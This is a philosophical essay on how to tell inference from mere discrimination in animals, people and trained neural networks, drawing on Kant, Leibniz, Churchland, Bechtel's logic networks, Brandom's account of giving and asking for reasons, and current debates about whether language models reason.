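# Telling inference from discrimination in animals and trained networks

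## Discrimination, association and inference

Animals, people and machines can all discriminate, which means responding differently to different kinds of things. Inference is the more specific ability to move from premises to a conclusion because the premises support it. Philosophers have argued for centuries, mostly about animals, over where discrimination ends and inference begins. The same question now arises about artificial neural networks, which are programs that acquire their abilities by training on examples.

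A thermostat on an outside wall tells cold weather from warm with a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a switch. A pigeon could learn a version of this task. If it gets grain for pecking at photographs of snowy fields and nothing for pecking at summer fields, after enough sessions it should peck mainly at the snow. A person in a windowless office can tell that it is cold without seeing or feeling the weather. When a colleague mentions that the pond outside has frozen over, she concludes that it is cold out because she knows that ponds freeze only when it is cold.

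A list of correct answers would not distinguish the thermostat, the pigeon and the person, but their responses to more information might. If the colleague adds that someone has put a chiller under the pond for the skaters, the person drops her conclusion, even though the pond is still frozen. This news would not affect the thermostat, and it is hard to see how it could affect the pigeon.

*Discrimination* means responding reliably and differently to different kinds of input. All three do that, and so does a parrot that squawks "red" at red things, an example the philosopher Robert Brandom made well known. The term doesn't specify how the system does it. *Association* is one way. An association is a link through which one state triggers another because the two occurred together, or earned a reward together, in the past. The thermostat has no associations, since it has never learned anything.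 *Inference* is moving from premises to a conclusion because the premises support it, or because the thinker treats them as supporting it. Philosophers disagree about what that "because" requires, so whether a particular animal or machine counts as inferring can depend on whose standard is used.

*Responsiveness to reasons* is wider than inference. It means adopting, keeping or dropping a belief or course of action according to what counts for or against it. The news about the chiller is a *defeater*, new information that removes or weakens the support a piece of evidence gave. It stops the frozen pond from being evidence that the weather is cold, without showing that the weather is warm.

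Discrimination can be sophisticated. Zentall (2023), in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, describes an experiment by Katz and Wright in which pigeons saw one colour photograph and then a second. If the two matched, pecking the second photograph brought a reward. If they differed, the bird had to peck a white square instead. The pigeons learned this and did very well with photographs they had never seen. This suggests that pigeons can respond to a relation between two pictures, even when the pictures are new, but it doesn't show whether they infer anything from that relation.

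The word "inference" also has two technical uses that are easy to confuse with the philosophical one. Statisticians use it for estimating an unknown quantity from data, as when a pollster estimates a country's views from a thousand interviews. A formula can produce the estimate whether or not anyone reasons. Engineers use it for running a trained model on new input, as opposed to training it. Every image classifier performs inference in this sense each time it labels a photograph, whether or not it infers in the philosophers' sense. Hermann von Helmholtz's idea that perception rests on unconscious inferences, however, is part of the philosophical dispute.

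### Conditioning, and how to undo it

*Associationist Theories of Thought*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the two experimental procedures from which the psychology of association grew. Ivan Pavlov gave dogs meat powder, which makes a dog salivate without any training, and paired it with a bell. Over time the bell alone made the dogs salivate. This is classical conditioning, which attaches an existing response to a new trigger. Edward Thorndike studied behaviour less like a reflex. He shut cats in puzzle boxes that opened when the cat lifted a lever, and the cats learned to lift it. He generalised the result in his Law of Effect of 1911, which holds that a response that brings satisfaction becomes more likely in the same situation, and one that brings discomfort becomes less likely. Psychologists call this kind of learning operant conditioning, and it is how the pigeon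 would learn to pick out snowy fields.

An association in the strict sense is only a causal link. For example, the thought of salt causes the thought of pepper, with no other thought in between and no claim about either. If thinking "green" makes someone think "toucan", they have not thereby thought that any toucan is green.

There are two accepted ways to weaken such a link. *Extinction* means presenting one item without the other until the link fades, as when a bell rings repeatedly and no meat comes. *Counterconditioning* reverses the value of a link between a thing and a good or bad feeling. For example, a person who has come to like ducks meets them repeatedly in unpleasant circumstances until the liking wears off. It is still unclear whether extinction erases the link, since fears that seemed to be gone sometimes come back. Extinction may instead leave the old link intact and add a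 stronger one that overrides it, perhaps only in the setting where the extinction took place.

Associations do not change in response to arguments or offers of money. Someone offered $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper will still associate them. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, will later feel sick at the smell of it, even after learning that the cause was poison in that one portion.

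In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) give two main differences between inference and association. Inference follows logical rules, and evidence is enough to change it, whereas an association changes only through more conditioning. For example, if you discover that bananas are really red and that you have been the victim of an elaborate prank, you will, other things being equal, stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana.

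The mark is a good one, but it applies to the transition between two thoughts, and the thoughts themselves may look the same whether or not the transition is an inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine someone who eats a banana every morning and thinks about breakfast every evening. In time, "I will eat a banana tomorrow" triggers "I will eat something yellow tomorrow" by habit alone. The second thought is a sensible conclusion from the first, given what bananas are like, but this person has not inferred it.

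A history of pairing also does not settle what a creature learned from it. A child whose father always makes dinner when he comes home may acquire a mere link between father and dinner, or may come to believe that if father is home then dinner will come soon. Only the belief can serve as a premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Jan De Houwer and his collaborators go much further and argue that all supposedly associative learning consists in forming and evaluating propositions. Their view is still disputed, but even without it, we cannot conclude that neural networks can contain only associations just because they learn from pairings and rewards.

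### Reasons for, and reasons acted on

"Reason" has two senses that matter here. A *normative* reason counts in favour of doing or believing something, while a *motivating* reason is one on which somebody actually acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may be both a normative reason for it and her motivating reason for introducing it. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company makes low-sugar drinks. She would then be doing what the normative reasons favour without acting on any of them.

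Motivating and normative reasons can each exist without the other, as a case from Parfit shows. A man jumps into a canal because of a false belief. He has a motivating reason to jump but only thinks he has a normative one. If the canal is frozen and he hasn't noticed, he also has a normative reason not to jump, but this doesn't stop him.

Some reasons merely explain. A drop in temperature is the reason the thermostat switched the heating on, but nobody thinks it was the thermostat's reason. Opinions differ on whether the pigeon acts for reasons of its own. On an influential view, an agent acts for a reason only if it takes that reason to favour the action. Critics point to animals and young children, who seem to act for reasons without having the concepts to think of their actions as good.

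The same distinction applies to belief. The frozen pond supports the conclusion that it is cold, but a thinker may believe this for some other reason. A system can therefore produce the answer that the evidence supports without having inferred it from the evidence, and a good test of inference must be able to detect when this happens.

### Kant's dog and Leibniz's astronomer

Immanuel Kant drew an early distinction between discriminating and judging in his 1762 essay on logic, *Die falsche Spitzfindigkeit der vier syllogistischen Figuren* ("The False Subtlety of the Four Syllogistic Figures"). Near the end, he disputes an unnamed scholar's claim that animals have distinct concepts. The scholar reasoned that an ox clearly represents its stall and also the stall's door, which is a mark of the stall. Kant answers that the ox would have to recognise the door *as* a mark of the stall, which takes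 more than representing the door clearly. Only someone who judges "this door belongs to this stall" recognises it in that way.

He then generalises, separating telling things apart from recognising the difference between them. *Logical* distinguishing means recognising that one thing is not another, which is always a negative judgement. *Physical* distinguishing means being driven to different actions by different representations. A dog distinguishes roast from bread physically, because the two cause different sensations, which give rise to different desires, without the dog needing to think that roast is not bread.

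Kant defines inference in terms of judgement, so on his account a creature that cannot judge cannot infer. To judge is to compare a thing with a mark, and to infer is to do so through an intermediate mark. In his example, everything rational is a spirit and the human soul is rational, so the human soul is a spirit.

According to Browning's *Meier, Reimarus and Kant on Animal Minds*, the unnamed scholar was Georg Friedrich Meier. Meier described a cow that watched someone open the door to the feed, tried to lift the bolt with her horn, and became so good at it that people had to find another way to lock the door. He concluded that she told bolt, door and feed apart and understood the sequence that connected them. Hermann Samuel Reimarus did not dispute the behaviour, but replied in 1760 that inborn drives can make an animal behave *as if* it compared its representations when it does not.

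Kant claims in his main text that no animal without reason can recognise a difference. He traces the power of judging to "inner sense", the capacity to make one's own representations the objects of one's thoughts, which he believed only rational beings have. His footnote is more cautious. He writes that we observe only the outward actions of animals, and that these indicate differences in what they desire, but it does not follow that they also judge. Browning's English rendering turns the footnote into a second denial, but the German makes only the weaker point about evidence. This weaker point has held up better because it needs no theory of inner sense and applies to any system that an observer knows only by its outputs.

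In the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz writes that memory gives animals a kind of succession that "imitates reason". A dog shown the stick that once hurt it howls and runs away because the sight brings back the pain associated with it. Teaching notes from SIUE, an American university, describe an alternative in which the dog gets from the sight of the stick to the thought of a beating through a general principle, "whenever a stick, a beating", though it would presumably run in either case.

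Leibniz thought that people, like dogs, go by past instances in three-quarters of their actions. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has, and only the astronomer judges this by reason. In the preface to his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, he argues that animals expect a new case to resemble the old ones in every respect, which is why people can trap them so easily. Someone who knows the cause of a regularity, however, can tell when to expect an exception. The Greeks and Romans always saw day and night alternate within twenty-four hours, but would have been wrong to expect the same near the North Pole.

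Leibniz reserved reason proper for minds that grasp necessary truths, such as those of mathematics. That standard excludes the person in the windowless office, whose conclusion about the weather is only probable. Leibniz's remark about exceptions is more useful because it suggests a behavioural test, which is to change the conditions that produced the old regularity and see whether the subject takes the change into account.

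### Neural networks and language models

A neural network consists of many simple *units* joined by connections, each with a number attached, its *weight*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the basic plan. Input units take values from outside, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture. They pass these on to "hidden" units in between, which pass their own values to the output units. A receiving unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection and adds up the results:

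activation = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)

Here the a's are the values of the sending units, the w's are the weights, and f is a simple adjustment, such as squeezing the sum into the range from 0 to 1. With incoming values of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.8 and −0.4, the sum is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. All the units do much the same arithmetic, so a network's abilities depend mainly on its weights.

*Training* sets the weights. To teach a network the pigeon's task, an engineer would collect photographs labeled "snow" or "no snow" and start with random weights. The network processes a photograph, and an algorithm compares its output with the label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer to the label. After many repetitions, the network may also sort photographs that were not in the training set.

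The same method works on text. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences built from a vocabulary of 23 words. In the hard cases, clauses separated the subject from its verb, as in "Any man that chases dogs that chase cats … runs", where the verb has to agree with "man" and not with the nearer plurals. On new sentences, the trained network activated the output units for all the grammatical continuations and no others. Gary Marcus objected that such networks could not extend this success to new vocabulary, and took that as a sign that they only associate instances and don't learn the rule. Meier and Reimarus had the same dispute about animals.

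Today's language models are much larger and have a different internal design, but their training also starts with *next-token prediction*, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers then usually train the model further, often by rewarding good answers. To generate text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, the program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Many models also write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before the final answer.

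Language models complicate the contrast between evidence and conditioning. A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so nothing like extinction happens during a conversation. Yet if a user adds that there is a chiller under the pond, the model may well withdraw its conclusion about the weather. This looks like a response to a defeater, but it could also be a learned response if the training text contained enough cases where a similar remark preceded a retraction.

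The distinction matters in practice because it affects how far we can trust a system on cases nobody has checked. Suppose a hospital's network reads chest scans well, and the hospital then buys a new scanner. If the network relied on some quirk of the old scanner's images, it may fail without warning. If a language model writes the report, the doctor will also want to know whether the reasons in it helped produce the diagnosis. If they didn't, checking them tells her little about whether to believe the next diagnosis.

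## Does sorting inputs rule out inference?

The hospital's network puts every chest scan it could receive into one of a few groups, such as "healthy" and "refer to a specialist". A *partition* is a division of all possible inputs into groups that receive the same response. Any trained classifier with fixed weights produces one, and some people conclude from this alone that no such network can infer. It helps to see how a network makes a partition before judging that argument, and five units are enough to show this.

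### A partition worked by hand

The task is exclusive-or, which means responding when exactly one of two inputs is on. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. The two hidden units and the output unit are threshold units, which fire (take the value 1) if a sum exceeds a fixed number and otherwise stay at 0:

- h₁ fires if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5
- h₂ fires if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5
- the output fires if h₁ − h₂ > 0.5

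In effect, h₁ detects that at least one input is on, and h₂ detects that both are.

| x₁, x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | h₁, h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

A single threshold unit cannot respond when exactly one of two inputs is on and stay off otherwise. Suppose it had weights w₁ and w₂ and fired whenever the weighted sum of its inputs exceeded a threshold t. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so t cannot be below 0. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on. If the four cases are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that should get a response are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

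The hidden layer solves the problem by moving the points. If we plot each case by its values of h₁ and h₂ instead, the two cases that need a response land on the same point, (1, 0), and a straight line can separate it from (0, 0) and (1, 1). This second plot shows the layer's *activation space*, the set of its possible activity patterns, with one dimension for each unit. Because the two cases now share a point, nothing after the hidden layer records which input was on.

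### Concepts as regions

The philosopher Paul Churchland built a theory of concepts on this idea. Training divides a network's activation space into regions, and he holds that concepts are such regions. The closer two points are in this space, the more similarly the network represents the corresponding things. In a network trained on the pigeon's photographs, snowy fields would occupy one region and summer fields another, and a frosty field might fall near the border.

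Churchland compares an activation space to a street map, which is a good guide when distances on it match distances in the town. He calls a similar match in an activation space "representational success" and offers it as a replacement for truth. On his account, an animal or a network can have knowledge without believing any proposition.

In 2011 Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman tested this on networks that classified photographs of faces as male or female. They trained one network on 44 of their 89 usable photographs and tested it on the other 45, and swapped the two sets for a second network. Both networks got about 89% of the unfamiliar faces right, but the faces clustered differently in the two activation spaces. Networks trained on all 89 photographs from different starting weights could also reach perfect scores with different clusters. So equally reliable networks can have different "maps",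 and we can call a network reliable before knowing anything about its distances. It is also unclear which measure of distance to use. A street map has an obvious one, but two faces could be close together on one mathematical measure and far apart on another.

Some evidence also supports Churchland. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laakso and Cottrell found that, by the measure they recommended, networks with different structures developed strongly similar activity patterns when trained on the same task. How closely two networks' maps match may depend on the task and the measure.

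Even with perfect agreement, the regions would show only which things a network treats alike, not whether any change from one activity pattern to another is a step from premises to a conclusion. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that similarity does not give a sentence truth conditions, and a premise has to be something that can be true or false. Similarity is also different from support. "The pond is frozen" and "the pond is not frozen" are alike in almost every respect but contradict each other, while "the pond is frozen" supports "it is cold out" even though the two look much less alike. A follower of Churchland can reject truth conditions as part of the theory Churchland wants to replace, but then needs a substitute for support as well.

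### The case against networks

According to the argument from sorting, a trained network cannot infer because it is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same output or the same probabilities. On this view, a fixed function only assigns inputs to groups, which is discrimination rather than inference.

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) objects to applying the word "reasoning" to language models. He takes the word to mean thinking about something logically and systematically. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that maps each possible context (the text so far, up to a maximum length) to probabilities for the next token. Training brings these probabilities closer to those in the training text but doesn't force them to follow logic.

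Højer proposes two measures of how far a model falls short. One is how much its probabilities shift when somebody rewords the context without changing the logic. The other, δ, concerns rules such as *modus ponens*, which leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". Suppose a user writes that it is raining and that if it is raining, the streets are wet. If the model gives "the streets are wet" a probability of 0.97, then δ for modus ponens is at least 0.03. Højer thinks a model may do well on both measures where the training text has the right regularities, but this isn't guaranteed. He is willing to call this "inference", but only in the statistician's sense.

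Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, hold that language models have a stochastic core, meaning one that works by probabilities, and only appear to perform *abduction*. Abduction is reasoning from an effect to a likely cause, as when someone comes home to a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thick oil and then settle on the battery, much as a mechanic would. On their account, the model is stringing together probable sentences, which read like reasoning because its training text contains many explanations written by people. They also hold that a person who sees smoke infers a real fire, whereas a model given the word "smoke" produces the word "fire" because the two often occur together.

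They limit the claim to text-only models that work by completing tokens. Part of their evidence is that these models make mistakes, such as offering an explanation when the evidence doesn't justify one. Such failures do count as evidence, but many of their examples involve GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. A failure that later models can avoid doesn't show that completing tokens rules out abduction.

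### Theorems, tables and rules

The weak point in the argument from sorting is the word "only", because a system that sorts its inputs may also be inferring. A program for sentential logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", can accept exactly the theorems, which are the formulas that come out true whatever the truth values of their parts. It accepts "if p then p" and rejects "if p then q". It might check every combination of truth values or search for a proof, but either way it sorts formulas into two groups. A logician who separates the theorems from a stack of formulas does the same, and we wouldn't say that this stops her from inferring.

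This doesn't show that the program infers, and plenty of philosophers would deny that it does. But they need a reason other than that it sorts inputs, because the logician sorts them too. Being a network doesn't rule out inference either. Exclusive-or is a standard component of computer circuits, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks can be built to mimic a computer's circuits. So if any program can infer, some network can, though training might never produce such a network.

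In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) connect next-token prediction with this kind of sorting by arguing that training a model to predict tokens amounts to showing it which strings belong to a language. They use an operation from the computer scientist Janusz Brzozowski that keeps only the strings starting with a given letter and removes that letter from each. If a language's only words are "cat" and "car", removing "c" leaves "at" and "ar", and then removing "a" leaves "t" and "r". Removing "t" next leaves the empty string, which shows that "cat" is in the language. Removing "b" instead leaves no strings, which shows that "cab" is not in the language.

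Gomes and Shyam conclude that next-token prediction is a method of acquiring a language and implies nothing about how a system then uses it. That seems right, but the comparison with theorems is limited because people write bad arguments as well as good ones. A model that accepted exactly the strings people write would therefore accept many fallacies.

Two systems can also produce the same partition in different ways. With 100 sentences to choose from for both p and q, there are 10,000 premise pairs of the form "p; if p then q", and the right response to each is q. One machine looks up the answer in a table with 10,000 rows. Another has a single rule: if the second premise is a conditional that begins with the first premise, give the rest of it as the answer. Both machines sort the pairs into the same 100 groups, one for each conclusion, so we couldn't use their answers to those pairs to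 tell them apart. Adding a 101st sentence creates 201 new pairs, which the rule can handle but the table can't because it has no rows for them.

Whoever built the table could have added the extra rows beforehand, and a large enough table could pass any finite test. Success on unfamiliar cases is therefore much weaker evidence of inference if the table might already have included them.

The rule may not be a model for all inference either. It works whatever the sentences are about, but the woman in the windowless office may have inferred that it was cold from the frozen pond by a content-specific transition. This is a step that depends on what its inputs are about.

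### Block's machine and the redescription fallacy

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up each reply in a table of every possible exchange. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Block's machine could pass without doing anything most people would call thinking, and he intended it as a counterexample to the test. Højer's map from contexts to probabilities can sound like the same machine, with a table that lists probabilities instead of replies.

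Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, reply that language models are not literally lookup tables. Models memorise some of their training text word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they also produce text that the training data did not contain. A full table would also be too large to store. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ contexts of 100 tokens, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model therefore has to compute its probabilities as it needs them. Højer accepts this, since he calls the kernel implicit, but describing a model as a map leaves out the computation, where any inference would have to take place.

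A better sceptical position, which Millière and Buckner also discuss, is that models *interpolate*, meaning that they succeed on cases similar enough to their training examples and become unreliable on less similar ones. This is a claim about how a model does its sorting, so evidence can count for or against it.

Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for the common argument that a language model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, because training adjusts it to reduce its errors in predicting the next token. They object that this argument ignores later rounds of training, which have other aims, and treats the goal of training as a complete description of the trained system. A model trained only to predict text may learn to translate, for example, because translating helps it predict some of the text.

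Højer comes close to the fallacy when he stresses that a language model, however complicated internally, still optimises for the most likely next token. Floridi and colleagues also come close when they conclude from the way models generate text that no abduction takes place. Rejecting the fallacy does not establish that models reason, so we have to examine the trained model to find out. Højer is right that training does not guarantee logical consistency, but people have no such guarantee either.

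### Learning logic as pattern recognition

William Bechtel had taught logic for years. In *Connectionism and the Mind*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002) describe how his students confused modus ponens ("if p then q; p; therefore q") with an invalid look-alike, affirming the consequent ("if p then q; q; therefore p"). Error rates of 25% were not unusual even on fairly straightforward tests, and some students changed right answers to wrong ones when the class went over the homework. Many of those who struggled began copying out a template for each form and comparing every problem with it, though they relied on the templates less with practice. Bechtel and Abrahamsen thought the students were learning to recognise patterns, and they trained a network to see whether it could learn to do the same.

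The arguments took twelve forms, six valid and six invalid, and used the letters A to D. Each form allows 12 ordered pairs of different letters and 4 combinations of negated and unnegated letters, which makes 12 × 12 × 4 = 576 arguments. The network had 14 input units. Each of the four letter positions used three units, two for the letter and one for whether it was negated, and the remaining two units gave the connective ("if … then", "or" or "not both"). Two hidden layers of ten units each led to three output units, two for the argument's form and one for whether it was valid, so guessing would be right one time in eight.

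After 3,000 passes through 192 of the arguments, the network judged all of them correctly, along with 139 of 192 new ones (72%, though the book prints 76%). Bechtel and Abrahamsen then trained it on both sets together, and it judged 161 of the remaining 192 correctly (84%). It did about as well as Bechtel's average students, but its first round of training alone took 576,000 trials, while even slow students need only a few hundred.

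*Natural Deduction in Connectionist Systems* (Bechtel, 1994) describes a completion task that used the same argument forms, in which a network had to supply a missing premise or conclusion. Bechtel then trained networks to construct proofs. At each step, one such network received the premises, the target conclusion and the lines so far, and had to produce the next line. For instance, it had to derive "s and q" from "p and q", "if p then not r" and "r or s". It learned from proofs that followed 14 patterns. It got 767 of 936 steps right (82%) on new proofs with the same patterns, and 198 of 252 (79%) on proofs with six patterns that were not in its training set.

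Bechtel and Abrahamsen conclude that people may learn formal logic as pattern recognition. On this view, the symbols are on the page, and the reasoner only has to recognise what to do next, without any mental mechanism that manipulates internal symbols. If this is right, people could carry out some of their inferences by sorting, with each act of recognition supplying the input to the next.

The networks give the idea modest support. The network that judged arguments represented each letter with two units, which have only four on-off combinations, and A to D use all four. It could not be given a fifth letter, so nobody could run the equivalent of the test with sentence 101.

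A later study also looked at how a network judged arguments. In *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, Berkeley reports that he and his colleagues trained a network on all 576 arguments, using a type of unit whose activity tends to fall into separate bands. One hidden unit had three bands, one for each connective. Every valid case of modus ponens produced the same combination of bands across the ten hidden units, and the features behind that combination nearly matched the textbook rule. However, the network did not check whether the conclusion and the second half of the conditional were both negated or both unnegated. This made no difference to its answers on the 576 arguments, because none of them resembled "if A then B; A; therefore not B". Presumably it would have judged that argument valid.

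Sorting inputs neither establishes inference nor rules it out, so something else must separate inference from mere discrimination. It may be how the system sorts, since the table, the rule and Berkeley's rule with a gap can agree on every case in a set and still work differently. Or it may be the thinker's attitude to the premises. A student who marks an argument valid while believing none of it has not drawn its conclusion. When Floridi and colleagues deny that language models have beliefs, they are raising this issue rather than one about sorting. The difference could also depend on the practice to which the system belongs. If the student tells the class that she accepts the premises, her classmates can insist that she accept the conclusion too or take something back, but nobody makes such demands of a network of 37 units.

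## Choosing a standard: taking part in giving and asking for reasons

On one view, inference depends on what the classmates do when they hold the student to the premises she accepted. In 1956 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that to call a state knowledge is to place it in the *space of reasons*, his name for the relations of justification between claims. Robert Brandom, who made the squawking parrot well known, developed this into a theory of what a speaker has to do to make a claim. By this standard, only someone who takes part in giving and asking for reasons can infer, because nobody else has premises to infer from.

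### Three responses to a red tie

Brandom, in *Tales of the Mighty Dead*, finds two parts in Sellars's account of observation. An observer must discriminate reliably, and the response must also commit the observer to a claim that can support other claims and may need support itself. Brandom thinks discrimination is necessary for knowledge of the world but far from sufficient, since even a chunk of iron discriminates between surroundings by rusting in some and not in others.

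Suppose someone holds up a red tie in front of a photocell device, a parrot and a shop assistant. The device measures light through coloured filters and plays a recording of "That's red" when an object reflects far more red light than green or blue. The parrot has learned to make the same sounds to get nuts. The shop assistant looks and says "That's red." Assume all three respond to exactly the same objects, so we can't tell them apart by how accurately they identify red things.

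The assistant's report that the tie is red implies that it is coloured and that it isn't green. If a supplier had told her only that it was scarlet, she could have concluded that it was red. She also knows what would count against her report, such as a red lamp over the counter, or a colleague taking the tie outside and finding that it is white. The parrot makes none of these connections. People can draw conclusions from its squawk, as they can from a pressure gauge, but in Brandom's view the squawk means nothing to the parrot.

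Adding more sounds wouldn't help much. An engineer could make the device play "That's coloured" straight after "That's red", and a trainer could teach the parrot the same sequence, but this would only be an association, like thinking of pepper after salt. If somebody pointed out the red lamp, the device and the parrot would both keep making the same sounds.

Brandom calls the parrot's kind of awareness *sentience* and the ability to apply concepts *sapience*. The device has neither, the parrot has sentience, and the assistant has both. Sellars's account of knowledge still groups the parrot with the device, because both only respond reliably.

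The assistant saw that the tie was red rather than inferring it. But Brandom holds that her words count as a report only because they can serve as a premise or a conclusion. On this view, no creature could have a language made up entirely of such reports, and a creature that can't infer can't observe that anything is red, however well it sorts red things from the rest.

In a story by Sellars, a tie seller called John identifies colours well in daylight but calls blue ties green under his shop's new electric lights. Once he understands the problem, he learns to say "It looks green" instead of "It's green". The tie still prompts the old response, but he no longer endorses it, because the lighting is a defeater, a reason to doubt what he would otherwise claim. A bird could learn to keep quiet under electric light, so its silence would be weak evidence of inference. John could also work out that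 a shop down the road with the same bulbs will have the same trouble.

### Keeping score

In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* (2015), Brandom describes the practice in terms of two statuses. A speaker takes on a *commitment* by making a claim. Her *entitlement* is her right to the claim, which she may have to defend by giving reasons.

Some claims commit a speaker to others. Suppose a listener believes that all the yachts in the harbour are sloops (single-masted sailing boats). If someone tells him that the yacht *John B.* is in the harbour, he will take her to be committed to its being a sloop, whether she knows it or not. Other claims only entitle a speaker to make further claims. The frozen pond entitles the woman in the windowless office to say that it is cold out, but she could accept that the pond is frozen without committing herself to that claim. The news about the chiller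 removes this entitlement. Two claims are *incompatible* if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with "it is red all over" and "it is green all over".

Participants keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. A customer, Ben, might keep score on the shop assistant, Ana, like this:

| What happens | Ana's commitments about the tie's colour | Is she entitled to them? |
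|---|---|---|
| Ana says "That's red" | It is red, it is coloured, it isn't green | Yes, because she is usually right about colours |
| Ben points out that the lamp is red | The same | Not until she answers him |
| Ana says "Well, it looks red" | None | She has nothing to defend |

On this theory, the content of a sentence is roughly the change it would make to each possible prior score. Ben's score for Ana may differ from her own, because he uses his own beliefs about lamps and yachts to work out what she has committed herself to. Brandom adds three social relations to the three described here. He claims that if a practice has all six, we could map it onto ours well enough to converse with its participants.

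Much of the reasoning in such a practice doesn't depend on logical form. Corfield, in *Brandom and material inference*, gives the example "C is west of D, so D is east of C". The inference fails if we replace "west of" with "larger than" and "east of" with "older than", so the original must be good because of what "west" and "east" mean. An inference that is good because of the meanings of its words is called a *material inference*. Sellars denied that people who make one are using modus ponens with an unspoken "if … then" premise. By this standard, Bechtel's students could do badly in a logic course and still be experts at inference. The woman's content-specific transition from the pond to the weather could also count as inference, though Brandom cares whether the step is correct and says little about the process in her head.

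### What it takes to follow a rule

Steps can be correct or incorrect only if participants are following rules in some sense. Brandom rejects two simple accounts of what following a rule is, and *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* (Sambrotta, 2026) uses that rejection against language models.

*Regularism* treats following a rule as behaving in a regular way. Suppose the parrot, trained on red things, also squawks "red" at a ripe orange. It has made a mistake if its rule was to squawk at red things, but not if its rule was to squawk at anything red or orange. Its behaviour so far fits the second rule better. Any behaviour fits some regularity, so regularity alone can't make a response wrong. The trainer can call the squawk a mistake because she wanted the bird to pick out red, but then she is the one supplying the standard of correctness.

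On the other account, *regulism*, following a rule requires consulting a statement of it. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, repeats Ludwig Wittgenstein's objection that the consulting would never end. If the assistant has a card that reads "Call a tie red if it matches this sample," she still has to use it correctly, by comparing the colours in good light and ignoring how shiny the cloth is. A second card could explain this, but she would have to use that one correctly too, so at some point she must know what to do without looking anything up.

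Brandom instead locates the rules in what people do when they treat a performance as right or wrong, such as correcting it, asking for a reason or no longer relying on the speaker. A critic can reply that if treating something as wrong is only a disposition to scold, Brandom has just moved the regularity from the speaker to her neighbours. Brandom answers in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that scolding can itself be right or wrong, and that other people assess it too. This avoids regularism, but he never explains correctness without already assuming it. His account also doesn't specify what an engineer would need to build a participant.

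The lookup table and the machine with a single rule for modus ponens both fail this standard, because neither treats any answer as a mistake.

### Animals and beginners

An obvious objection is that the standard leaves out animals and infants, and Brandom accepts much of this. He also recognises another model of rationality, on which being rational means being good at getting what one wants. He calls this "the reason of Odysseus, rather than of Aristotle", and a defender of the standard could grant it to a clever crow. But the crow makes no claims, so it has no premises in Brandom's sense, and no experiment on how it chooses between two cups would change that. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know whether the crow worked out where the food was.

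Brandom's account can also seem to make understanding all or nothing. If "red" gets its content from a web of inferences, it is unclear whether a three-year-old understands the word when she knows that red things aren't green but has never heard of scarlet. Brandom can reply that grasping a concept is practical know-how, which comes in degrees. As the sloop example shows, a speaker can also be committed to things she hasn't worked out, so adults can hold the child to "that's red" before she has mastered all that follows from it. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how many of these inferences a beginner must grasp before her sounds become claims.

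How a trained creature comes to take part in the practice is harder to explain. Sellars thought that a child first picks up habits of response one at a time, and that these amount to using a concept only when she has enough of them. Adults help by treating the child as a speaker early on. If she says "red" and her father answers "No, that's orange", he is treating her as having made a commitment that she has to answer for, which is how Sambrotta describes correction. By the time she tells him that he has got a colour wrong, she is keeping score on him. This is a plausible account of how adults pass the practice on to children, but it can't explain how the practice began, when no adults were already taking part.

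It also matters for machines, because if a child can enter the space of reasons through rewarded habits, training by reward can't be enough to prevent a language model from entering it too.

### Are language models in the game?

A model trained only on text is nearly the parrot's opposite. It can produce "scarlet things are red" and "nothing is red and green all over", but it has never responded to a red thing. Brandom calls moves from sentence to sentence "empty" in a system that has no moves from perception into language. On that view, the text-only model fails because it can't discriminate. The objection applies to fewer systems than it used to, since many models now take photographs as well as text.

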